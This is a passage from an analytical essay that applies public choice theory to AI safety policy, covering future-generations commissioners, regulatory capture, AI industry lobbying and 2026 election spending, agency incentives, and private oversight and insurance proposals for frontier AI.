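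Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members, all sitting members of parliament, study long-term questions and respond to the report on the future that each government produces, but they cannot block a law. The committee has lasted over thirty years, though its influence on any particular decision is hard to trace.

Wales went further with its Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015. The act requires public bodies to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, and it created a commissioner to advise them. The commissioner's strongest power is to investigate a public body under section 20 of the act. The body has to cooperate and reply to the commissioner's recommendations, but it does not have to follow them. By March 2026 the commissioners had used this power only twice, according to *Fit for the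 Future?* (2026), a review of the act by the Welsh parliament's Equality and Social Justice Committee. The commissioner's office had a budget of £1.6 million to guide a public sector that spends almost £30 billion, and it got that budget from the government it was supposed to hold to account.

The committee found good practice in places but no system-wide change. Public bodies were still putting short-term budget pressures first, according to the Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026). Even under the act, the health service cut its funding for prevention, which the commissioner's 2025 report called "an act of collective self-sabotage" (quoted in the BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*). The Welsh Government also rejected a proposal to set aside money for prevention, because it wanted local bodies to control their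 own budgets. It is hard to know how much worse things would have been without the act.

The commissioner is still free to criticise. In October 2026 he urged ministers not to "take Wales backwards" with their plans for the M4 motorway, as Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. He has also called for a pause on all AI data centres in Wales, according to Future Generations Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres*, though he cannot order one.

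Stronger offices have not lasted as long. In 2008 Hungary's parliament elected an ombudsman for future generations, who could investigate complaints and go to court over decisions that threatened the environment. A new constitution merged the office into that of a general ombudsman in 2012, and a deputy with weaker powers took over the work. Israel's commissioner for future generations could delay legislation, and the post disappeared after a single term. Suzanna Nesom and Eleanor Mackillop, academics who gave evidence to the Senedd Equality and Social Justice Committee, blamed the post's considerable powers for its abolition.

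The pattern is what public choice theory would predict, though four cases are too few to establish a rule, and Hungary's government was rewriting the whole constitution at the time. Politicians can tolerate an adviser they are free to ignore, but they have a reason to abolish the post of an official who can stop their projects, and the people that official represents cannot vote against them for doing so. The Welsh committee wants to let the commissioner start legal challenges, which would make the office more effective but might also give ministers more reason to get rid of it.

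### How soon AI could do harm

The fact that future people have no say in politics does little to explain why states would underprotect against a catastrophe that today's voters would live to see. Even a chance of being affected seems to influence people's choices. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which players left more for the next generation when they had a 50% chance of belonging to it. The effect disappeared when players heard recordings of people chatting.

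Current forecasts place much of the risk from AI within the lifetimes of people now alive. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% to 10%, depending on how fast AI progresses. No more than a tenth of that risk comes by 2030. If the rest is spread evenly over the remainder of the century, a person who lives to 80 would face about four-fifths of the total risk if they are 20 today, and a little over half if they are 40.

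Older forecasts of AI progress lead to much the same conclusion. Shulman and Thornley cite a 2022 survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. Toby Ord had earlier given even odds of human-level AI by 2120. Progress since then makes both dates look late, but even in 2059 a voter who is now 45 would be 78. An AI-aided biological attack or cyberattack would not require such capable AI, and could happen during the current term of office. If states neglect these dangers, it must be mainly for other reasons, such as the weak rewards for preventing disasters that voters never see.

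Counting future people still widens the gap between what states do and what they should do, as it did in Jones's model. Some protections help hardly anyone now alive. Shulman and Thornley's example is refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation, which they think governments should fund only as far as living people are willing to pay. That is a sensible limit for a democracy, but it means future people get only as much protection as the living choose to give them, as public choice theory predicts.

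The timing of harm matters more when a small group seizes power and keeps it. Living citizens would suffer at once, so they have good reason to resist. But past dictators have depended on soldiers and officials who could desert them. AI could replace many of those people, so a regime might last far longer. If such a regime did equal harm every year for 200 years, only 20% of the harm would fall in the first 40 years, when most victims would be people alive today. Discounting at 3% a year raises that share to about 70%, so a standard cost-benefit analysis would make the harm to later generations seem a minor addition.

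Gradual loss of human influence fits the prediction best, because the savings come first and the damage later. For example, a ministry might save $3 million now by letting AI take over its planning decisions, then suffer $10 million in damage thirty years later, when no official understands the system well enough to overrule it. At a discount rate of 5% a year, that damage is worth only $2.3 million today, so the ministry's economists would approve the change. Their calculation also assumes that later voters could reverse the decision, but they may no longer be able to. However, if AI takes over such work within a decade or two, many of the people who approved the change will have to live with the result.

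## Organised companies and an unorganised public

Even when the people in danger are alive and can vote, they may lose out to the few companies that would have to pay for protecting them. Suppose a safety rule would cost each of six AI firms $1 billion and be worth $60 to each of 340 million Americans. The public would gain $20.4 billion, over three times the firms' loss of $6 billion, so the government should adopt the rule. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why the government might still reject it.

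Suppose also that every $10 million of lobbying moves the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points. A firm that spends $10 million against the rule saves $50 million on average, so it will lobby even if the other five do nothing. A citizen who gives $10 to a campaign for the rule can expect to gain about three ten-thousandths of a cent. If all 340 million citizens gave $10, the campaign would have $3.4 billion, but each is better off keeping the money and hoping the others give. Most will never hear of the rule, because they have so little reason to study it.

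The firms have a free-rider problem too, since $10 million paid by one firm saves all six a combined $300 million. But with only six firms, each can see who isn't paying. Olson thought large groups organise mainly when they can compel people to join, as some unions do, or offer members something outsiders can't have, such as cheap insurance. The 340 million people in the example have no way to do either.

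### What politicians offer each side

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation, because a government can keep out their competitors. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes Stigler's conclusion that regulation is "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture. Part of Stigler's evidence was American states' limits on truck weights in the early 1930s. States set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, and tighter ones where railways carried freight over short distances, on which trucks could compete.

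Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, pointed out in 1976 that a politician who gave an industry everything it wanted would lose too many votes elsewhere. Peltzman wrote about the prices that regulators set, but the reasoning carries over to safety. Suppose voters notice only a share, a, of the benefit they get from a rule, while the firms notice all of the cost. A politician who wants support from both will make the rule stricter until

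a × MB = MC

where MB is the public's benefit from the last bit of strictness and MC is its cost to the firms. If a is 1, this is Samuelson's rule. If a is lower, the politician stops too soon.

If voters notice a fifth of the full rule's $20.4 billion benefit, the rule gets $4.1 billion of support against $6 billion of opposition, and it fails. A milder rule that only makes firms report accidents might cost them $0.5 billion and be worth $5 billion to the public. It would get $1 billion of support against $0.5 billion of opposition, so it would pass. Peltzman's version therefore predicts weak rules more often than no rules. It also predicts that the full rule will pass once voters notice about 29% of its benefit, as they might after a well-publicised accident.

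### Four kinds of politics

The political scientist James Q. Wilson objected in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that capture is only one of several possible outcomes. He sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits are each concentrated on a few people or spread over many. The AI examples here are not from Wilson.

| | A few people pay | Many people pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people benefit** | Interest-group politics: news publishers fight AI firms over the use of articles as training data | Client politics: a law shields AI developers from lawsuits |
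| **Many people benefit** | Entrepreneurial politics: the government makes developers of the most capable models test them for dangers | Majoritarian politics: taxpayers fund a network that detects new pathogens |

Stigler's theory works best for client politics. The rule for the six firms belongs to entrepreneurial politics, where Olson would expect the public to lose, but Wilson noted that it sometimes wins. In the 1960s and 1970s, Congress passed car safety and clean air laws over the objections of powerful manufacturers. Passing them took what Wilson called a policy entrepreneur, such as the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who could use a scandal or disaster to make voters care. After the public loses interest, though, the agency that enforces the law still has to deal with the industry every week.

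Some protections against AI risks have supporters who are already organised. Banks and hospitals would gain directly from rules that made AI companies guard against cyberattacks, and their trade associations could lobby for those rules. Loss of control would harm everyone, so no industry has a special reason to lobby for protection against it.

Companies may also support a rule because they profit from it. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle used bans on Sunday alcohol sales to illustrate how such companies can end up allied with moral campaigners. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because legal sellers had to close for the day. Politicians could take money from the bootleggers and justify the bans with the Baptists' arguments. The AI equivalent would be an alliance between campaigners who fear a catastrophe and a leading developer that could meet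 a rule more easily than its rivals.

Yandle's story gives more reason to distrust the details of a rule than its purpose. A Sunday ban on alcohol sales may reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit from it. But if bootleggers help to draft the ban, it is unlikely to include more police patrols to catch illegal sellers.

### How AI companies try to shape policy

In 2024 Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen of them described companies setting the policy agenda, 13 mentioned direct advocacy and 10 mentioned influence over academic research. The experts mostly feared that this influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The interviews recorded impressions, so they can't show how much the companies changed policy.

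AI developers were still spending very little on lobbying at that time. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2025 that OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Gordon Tullock raised a similar puzzle in 1972 when he asked why companies pay so little for government favours if governments sell favours worth billions. Perhaps politicians have less to sell than Stigler thought, because voters would punish them, or perhaps lobbyists mainly provide information, which costs a company little because it knows far more about its products than officials do.

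Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs that companies dominate the supply of information to regulators. Federal agencies usually have to invite public comments before they issue a rule. Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments from 40 federal consultations on AI. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from companies. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. Company comments should have cited the most sources if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators.

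Many members of the public submitted comments, but often brief ones. Tran and colleagues started with 13,698 comments and excluded 10,452 for being too short, including 8,327 from individuals. Writing a paragraph to an agency takes a few minutes, but writing a comment the agency can use may take weeks, and few people will spend weeks on a benefit worth $60 to them.

Counting citations misses most of the ways a company might influence an agency. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies have an enormous advantage in lobbying, in the media and in testimony to Congress, and a company with direct access to a minister has less need to submit evidence that an agency could cite. They also cite Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has argued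 that a rule matching a company's wishes is not proof of capture. The company may have been right, or the agency may have had the same idea for other reasons.

### Two networks of AI money

People and companies in the AI industry spent far more on the 2026 American elections than they had on lobbying in 2024. Most of the election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates.

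The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traces $125 million of its funding to OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and that firm's founders. The network's main aim is a single national framework for AI that would override state laws, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). It also tries to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher rules. Congress had already refused such an override in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which suggests that the industry does not always get what it wants.

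Its main opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. The priorities of the nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action, include more openness from AI companies, controls on chip exports and keeping state laws unless there is a strong federal standard (Axios, *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*, 2026). The nonprofit does not have to name its donors. It had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave it $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. The company barred it from using either gift to influence the election of any candidate (Anthropic, 2026). This condition may limit election spending less than it seems to, because a gift for policy work lets the nonprofit spend other donors' money on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario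 Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money.

Smaller groups also supported regulation. The Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that two Democratic operatives formed Guardrails Alliance in June with money from current and former OpenAI employees and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funded another super PAC, You Can Push Back.

Both big networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Koltai describes two advertisements that Leading the Future funded. One praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and the other called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups did much the same, and the advertisements on both sides often didn't mention AI. Both networks probably left it out because they doubted that it would decide many votes. If only Leading the Future had done so, the most likely reason would be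 that light regulation is unpopular.

Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. This made it harder for voters to find out who was paying. A watchdog group says routing the money this way broke disclosure rules.

### The Bores primary

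*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) includes other pro-safety groups and puts the support at $19 million.

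Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Leading the Future, which had targeted Bores, gained little in policy from his defeat, because Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue the same agenda. Lasher told supporters that he would not take his cues from either company. Leading the Future's money may not have decided the result, since observers had expected Lasher to win and he had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor.

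Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. An $8 million attack on one assemblyman could discourage hundreds of state legislators from writing AI bills. If it discouraged 400, it would cost $20,000 per legislator. But those legislators could also see that Bores attracted about twice as much money in support, and that the winner kept his policies. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores thought the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

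### The November results

The industry became more cautious after the primaries. Sledge calculated that by late October only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Across the whole election cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

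The table lists some races in which AI money met real competition. Most of the figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), and the South Carolina figure comes from Stan.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result in November |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, House district 1 | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her afterwards | Buckhout lost |
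| Colorado, House district 8 | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R). You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D) in his primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama, House district 2 | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |

Most of the Republicans that either side backed in close races lost. Even before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

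White also reports that crypto and AI groups together lost nine of the twelve competitive races with results by the next morning. AI groups had spent in six of those nine races, but crypto groups spent far more in total, including $64 million on the Ohio Senate race. AI donors were not the only ones to do badly. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, points out that Elon Musk's candidate lost in Texas and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Democrats won control of Congress, and a national swing of that kind defeats many Republicans regardless of who funds their advertisements.

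### What wins and losses can show

By July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates in primaries and 25 had won, according to CNBC. This record does not show that the group changed any result, because a group that backs favourites will win most of its races anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this for Fairshake, the main crypto network and a model for the AI groups. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

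Close races are more informative, but one election has too few of them to reveal even a worthwhile effect. Suppose a group's money raises its candidates' chances from 50% to 55% in twelve close races. On average, they will win 6.6 races instead of 6, but luck alone often shifts the total by two.

A group that loses every election may still have influence, because a legislator who fears it may drop a bill before anyone else hears about it. Comparing the bills and votes of legislators the group threatened with those of similar legislators it left alone would reveal more about its influence than its election results do.

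Some donors plainly want access to politicians more than they want to help a candidate win. Citation Needed, White's newsletter, lists direct gifts from AI companies and executives of $108,887 to Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and $104,300 to Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats. Both held safe seats and hardly needed the money to win. The donors would gain more from a hearing with whichever party controlled the House. In April, Anthropic set up its own committee, which collects voluntary contributions from employees and gives to both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

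### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, test companies and their models periodically, and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The bill would also override some state laws.

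Fifty deaths is a low threshold for a catastrophe, so the main limit on the government's power is that the danger must be "imminent". Officials might suspect that a model was hiding its aims, or that it would help someone build a pathogen in two years' time, but be unable to prove that the danger was imminent. Companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators would still have an incentive to be lenient if companies could choose whom to hire next time.

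Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. The company replied that the draft represented proposals it had been making publicly since June, but conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

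Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the company had shared the draft bill with a small number of offices and that the text left out some of what Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and rejects this defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. In his view, a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it is asking for, and they will treat the text as a starting point for compromise.

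Yandle would expect this draft from a company that shares a cause with campaigners but writes the details to suit itself. A company that wanted stronger rules but thought Congress would pass only weak ones might also write it. Anthropic had said publicly in July that governments should be able to "slow or block" models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, and the draft includes a narrow version of that power. Whether Anthropic supports or resists the FRONTIER Act as it moves through Congress will be better evidence of what the company wants.

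Hashim also fears that a weak law would prevent a stronger one. Peltzman's reasoning supports him. In the earlier example, once Congress has passed the mild reporting rule, the full rule adds only $15.4 billion in benefits for $5.5 billion in costs. Voters would have to notice 36% of the remaining benefit for the full rule to pass, up from 29%. But a weak law would create evaluators and reporting duties that Congress could later strengthen, and it would protect people in the meantime.

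Yandle's Baptists never see the bootleggers' draft. These campaigners did, thanks to a leak, and within four days they had a promise of changes.

### Whether safety rules entrench leading firms

By contrast, Dickinson argues that laws written for a particular technology, such as AI, entrench the companies they are meant to restrain, because large firms help to write them and small ones struggle to comply. If a testing regime costs each company $50 million a year, a company with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.5% of it on testing, while a company with $100 million spends half. Dickinson would rely instead on existing general laws, such as those that let people sue for harm.

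The objection is weaker for rules that cover only the most capable models, since few small companies train them. Lawsuits are also a poor substitute for rules against catastrophes because, as Wiener argued, the threat of being sued does too little to make companies careful.

The donors' behaviour only partly supports the idea that safety rules suit the leading developers. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups, so it has good reason to fear rules that favour established firms. Anthropic is a leading developer and supports regulation, which also fits the idea. But OpenAI is a leading developer too, and its president is one of the largest donors on the other side. Market position evidently does not determine which rules a company's leaders want.

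A rule that entrenches the leading companies could still be worth having. Customers would probably pay higher prices, but fewer companies would be racing, which usually makes a disaster less likely in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The rule would also concentrate power in fewer companies, which matters if the danger is that a small group will use AI to take over a state.

### Rival companies, rich donors and public opinion

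By late June 2026, pro-safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on the elections and groups that favour lighter rules had spent $22 million, according to figures that Rogelberg cites. From Olson's logic alone, one would expect heavy spending against safety rules and almost none in favour. But the AI companies turned out to have differing interests. Kovacevich traces the split to Anthropic's support for state AI laws, which began in 2024 with cautious backing for a California bill that the governor vetoed. He doubts that Leading the Future would exist without that support.

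In Wilson's terms, a company with a large stake in a rule can turn entrepreneurial politics into interest-group politics. The public then gains a rich ally, but only for protections the company also wants. Public First Action opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard. Meanwhile, its best-known donor was circulating a bill that would override some state laws in exchange for a federal standard many campaigners considered weak.

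Much of the safety money came from donors other than Anthropic. When Public First Action announced that it had raised $80 million, Anthropic had given only $20 million, so others must have given about $60 million. Philanthropists have paid for AI safety research and policy groups for about a decade, above all through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main funders are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Olson's citizen gives nothing because they count only their own $60 benefit from the rule. Someone who counts everyone's benefit has a much stronger reason to give. In the example of the six firms, $1 million of lobbying raises the rule's chances by half a percentage point, which is worth $102 million to the public. A few rich altruists can therefore fund protection that millions of ordinary citizens will not. But that protection depends on the altruists' judgement about which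 dangers matter, and on their staying rich and interested.

Most Americans say they favour regulating AI. In a poll that Anthropic cited when it announced its first gift to Public First Action, 69% said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. In an NBC News poll in March 2026, 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Yet when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked 29th in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that so few people will vote on, as Olson and Downs would both have expected.

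Public opposition to AI may soon become impossible to ignore. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger about data centres with helping Democrats to win. The winning candidate for the Senate in South Carolina called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the AI super PACs had avoided contested races because they realised how unpopular AI had become. If the experts are right, the public's diffuse interest restrained the AI companies' concentrated one, even though the public had not organised.

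That anger is mostly about things people can see, such as a large building near their homes or the loss of a job. On the day of the midterms, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Many were protecting their own neighbourhoods, where the harms would fall on relatively few people, who therefore had a strong reason to vote. A developer can often build elsewhere, and keeping a data centre out of one county does not introduce checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

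## Risks that governments create themselves

A government that stands up to the AI companies still acts through officials, and public choice theory assumes that officials also look after their own interests, such as bigger budgets, more power and less blame. These motives can lead them to protect the public, but also to spend money on the wrong dangers or become a danger themselves.

### Agencies that seek bigger budgets

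In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, the economist Niskanen (1968) expected officials to seek the largest budget they could get for their agency, because their pay, reputation and power tend to grow with it. A larger budget also tends to help officials get things done, so even public-spirited officials have a reason to ask for more.

A shop charges by the item, so customers stop buying when the next item isn't worth its price. An agency offers the legislature a year's work for a year's budget. If legislators don't know what the work costs, the agency can ask for a budget as large as the work's full value to the public. In Niskanen's main example, the first unit of output is worth $200 and each further unit is worth $1 less than the one before, while the average cost starts at $75 and rises with output.

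| | Best for the public | What the agency obtains |
|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 100 | 167 |
| Value to the public | $15,000 | $19,444 |
| Cost | $10,000 | $19,444 |
| Public's net gain | $5,000 | $0 |

The agency produces two-thirds more than it should, and the losses on the later units cancel out the gains on the earlier ones. An auditor would find no waste, because nobody could produce those 167 units more cheaply. The suppliers' gain rises from $1,250 to $3,472. Niskanen thought the pressure to keep an agency, or even a war, going would come mainly from the agency itself and its suppliers.

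Taken literally, the theory predicts that states protect too much against any risk that an agency exists to handle. It helps explain neglect only because agencies compete for the same tax money, and a new agency has few staff or suppliers to argue for it.

Miller and Moe replied that legislators can bargain too. In their model, budget-seeking officials don't necessarily produce too much, and the result depends mainly on how the legislature supervises them. Niskanen later revised his theory. According to the reading notes at adambrown.info, he came to think officials care about the discretionary budget, the money left over after paying for the agency's output. If an agency gets $100 million for inspections that cost $70 million, it has $30 million to spend as it likes. In this version, a bigger budget may not buy any more inspections.

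### Why regulators fear visible mistakes

Since 1962, companies have had to prove to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug works before they can sell it. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that this requirement sharply reduced innovation. The number of new drugs based on a new chemical fell from about 42 a year in 1951–1962 to 16 a year in 1963–1970. Peltzman estimated that patients lost far more by going without good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, with a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

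Peltzman's estimate covers the costs of the rule, not the motives of the people enforcing it. A common explanation for such costs is that officials get more blame for approving a harmful drug than for rejecting a useful one. Suppose a drug has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 1,000 people. Approving it saves 800 lives on average. But if the drug kills people, their families will know whom to blame, while patients who die without it will rarely know that it could have saved them. An official who expects blame for every death the drug causes, but for only 1% of the deaths it would have prevented, will reject it. The official will approve it only if they expect blame for more than about 11% of the deaths it would have prevented.

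People still dispute whether the FDA is too strict. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) also compares the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with uses the agency has not assessed. It concludes that the agency does more harm than good. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive is more cautious, because people disagree about how large the risks and benefits are and how to value them. Comparing the years before and after 1962 also cannot rule out other causes, such as chemists having already found the easiest drugs.

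*Peltzman Revisited* finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. The faster approval fits the explanation based on blame, because COVID-19 deaths were in the news every day and officials had good reason to fear being blamed for acting too slowly.

### Strict about small harms, lax about large ones

An official can be blamed for a bad approval only if the law requires an approval. An FDA official has to approve each new drug, but no American official has to approve the release of an AI model. Fear of blame can therefore make a licensing agency too cautious, while a government that doesn't license products does nothing.

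An AI system might miss one tumour in a hundred on X-rays where doctors miss three. Each tumour the system misses harms a patient, who may sue, so a medical regulator may keep the system out of hospitals for years. In the same country, a company may sell synthetic DNA without checking its customers. No disaster has happened yet, and no official's job depends on preventing one. Such a country regulates the first product too much and the second too little, which a count of its AI rules would not show.

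### The case against a central AI regulator

Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center, used public choice theory to argue against having a single government agency regulate frontier AI. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball accepts that the most capable AI systems could do grave harm and that existing law is not enough, but he objects to the government regulating them directly.

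Ball first discusses the risk that AI companies capture the regulator, but he worries more about capture by other groups. AI threatens the income of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies, which are among the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A central regulator would give them all one place to lobby for rules that slow AI down, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check an AI system's work. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts in the open. This is a good argument against a regulator with power over every use of AI, but a weaker one against an agency that deals only with catastrophes, because a lawyers' association, for example, gains nothing from a rule on pathogen research.

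Ball also asks why government should have a monopoly on regulation when people distrust monopolies in most other things. Government agencies are slow to adopt new technology, and he doubts that anyone can oversee advanced AI without using it. He expects Congress to underfund a regulator even if both parties support it. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips but has outdated computer systems and inadequate funding. The bureau is nearly the opposite of Niskanen's oversized agency, and it shows that officials who seek larger budgets don't always get them.

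Ball's last premise is that a neutral private body would win AI companies' trust more easily than a government agency would. The companies need to share safety information, but sharing it directly could break competition law, and they may not want to give trade secrets to an agency that could use them in a prosecution. Ball doesn't claim that government can't hire experts, since by most accounts the British and American AI safety institutes had hired well.

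Under his proposal, a government commission would license several private oversight bodies. An AI developer could choose one, meet its standards and undergo a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's AI could not sue the developer unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The bodies would compete on cost and methods.

The bargain mainly concerns biological attacks, cyberattacks and other harm caused by users. If a model escaped during a company's own tests and harmed outsiders, victims could still sue. Ball also allows for a version that weakens or removes the protection for very large harms, such as those above $500 million.

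### Overseers who compete for customers

Competition helps when customers want what is good for everyone, but here the customers would be the AI companies, which may prefer the overseer that asks the fewest questions. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent overseer's licence, and all the companies that overseer had certified would then lose their legal protection.

Whether this would work depends on how likely the commission is to revoke a company's legal protection. Suppose a lenient overseer saves a company $80 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost it $2 billion. The company should avoid the lenient overseer only if the yearly chance of revocation is above 4%. If the commission notices leniency only after a disaster, and a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the company's expected loss is $20 million a year. That is less than the $80 million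 it saves, so it should choose the lenient overseer.

Ball's scheme includes regular audits of the overseers, which would raise their chance of getting caught. But a government commission would do the auditing, and it could suffer from the poor funding and outdated technology that Ball expects of a government regulator. It might also hesitate to revoke the licence of an overseer responsible for half the industry. The scheme reduces the government's workload, but still requires a competent agency to check the overseers' work.

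### Damage too large to pay for

Legal protection is worth less to a "judgment-proof" company, one that couldn't pay the full damages anyway. Suppose an AI company has $100 billion in assets and runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only its assets, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. It won't spend $300 million a year on a precaution that would remove the risk, though society would be $700 million a year better off if it did.

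In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers requiring such companies to buy insurance. A policy covering the full $1 trillion would cost at least $1 billion a year. If the insurer charged less to a company that took the $300 million precaution, the company would take it. The insurance has to be compulsory because a company that expects to go bankrupt after a disaster has little reason to buy it. A policy covering only $100 billion would add $100 million to the $100 million the company already expects to lose, and the $200 million total is still less than the precaution costs.

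Trout cites evidence that companies with too few assets take less care with environmental hazards, and that compulsory insurance can help. Insurers sometimes pay for public goods too. For example, American car insurers jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in a crash.

Insurance can also increase risk, because a company that no longer bears its own losses may become careless. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, much as Ball's overseers might relax their standards. Trout therefore recommends a single specialised insurer for the largest AI developers, preferably one they own together, so that each has a reason to watch the others. He would also forbid a developer from insuring itself through its own subsidiary. Ball and Trout both propose private oversight, but Ball relies on competition, which Trout mostly wants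 to avoid.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a stake in the idea. But insurers have a clear advantage over Ball's private bodies because they lose their own money when they are too lenient. This advantage ends once the harm exceeds an insurer's funds, because the insurer is then judgment-proof too. No insurer would have to pay after human extinction, so insurers have no financial reason to prevent it. Insurance is most useful against accidents that are very costly but leave courts working and insurers solvent. It also can't restrain people who intend to do harm, such as terrorists, so someone still has to police them, most obviously the state.

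### Governments as a cause of catastrophe

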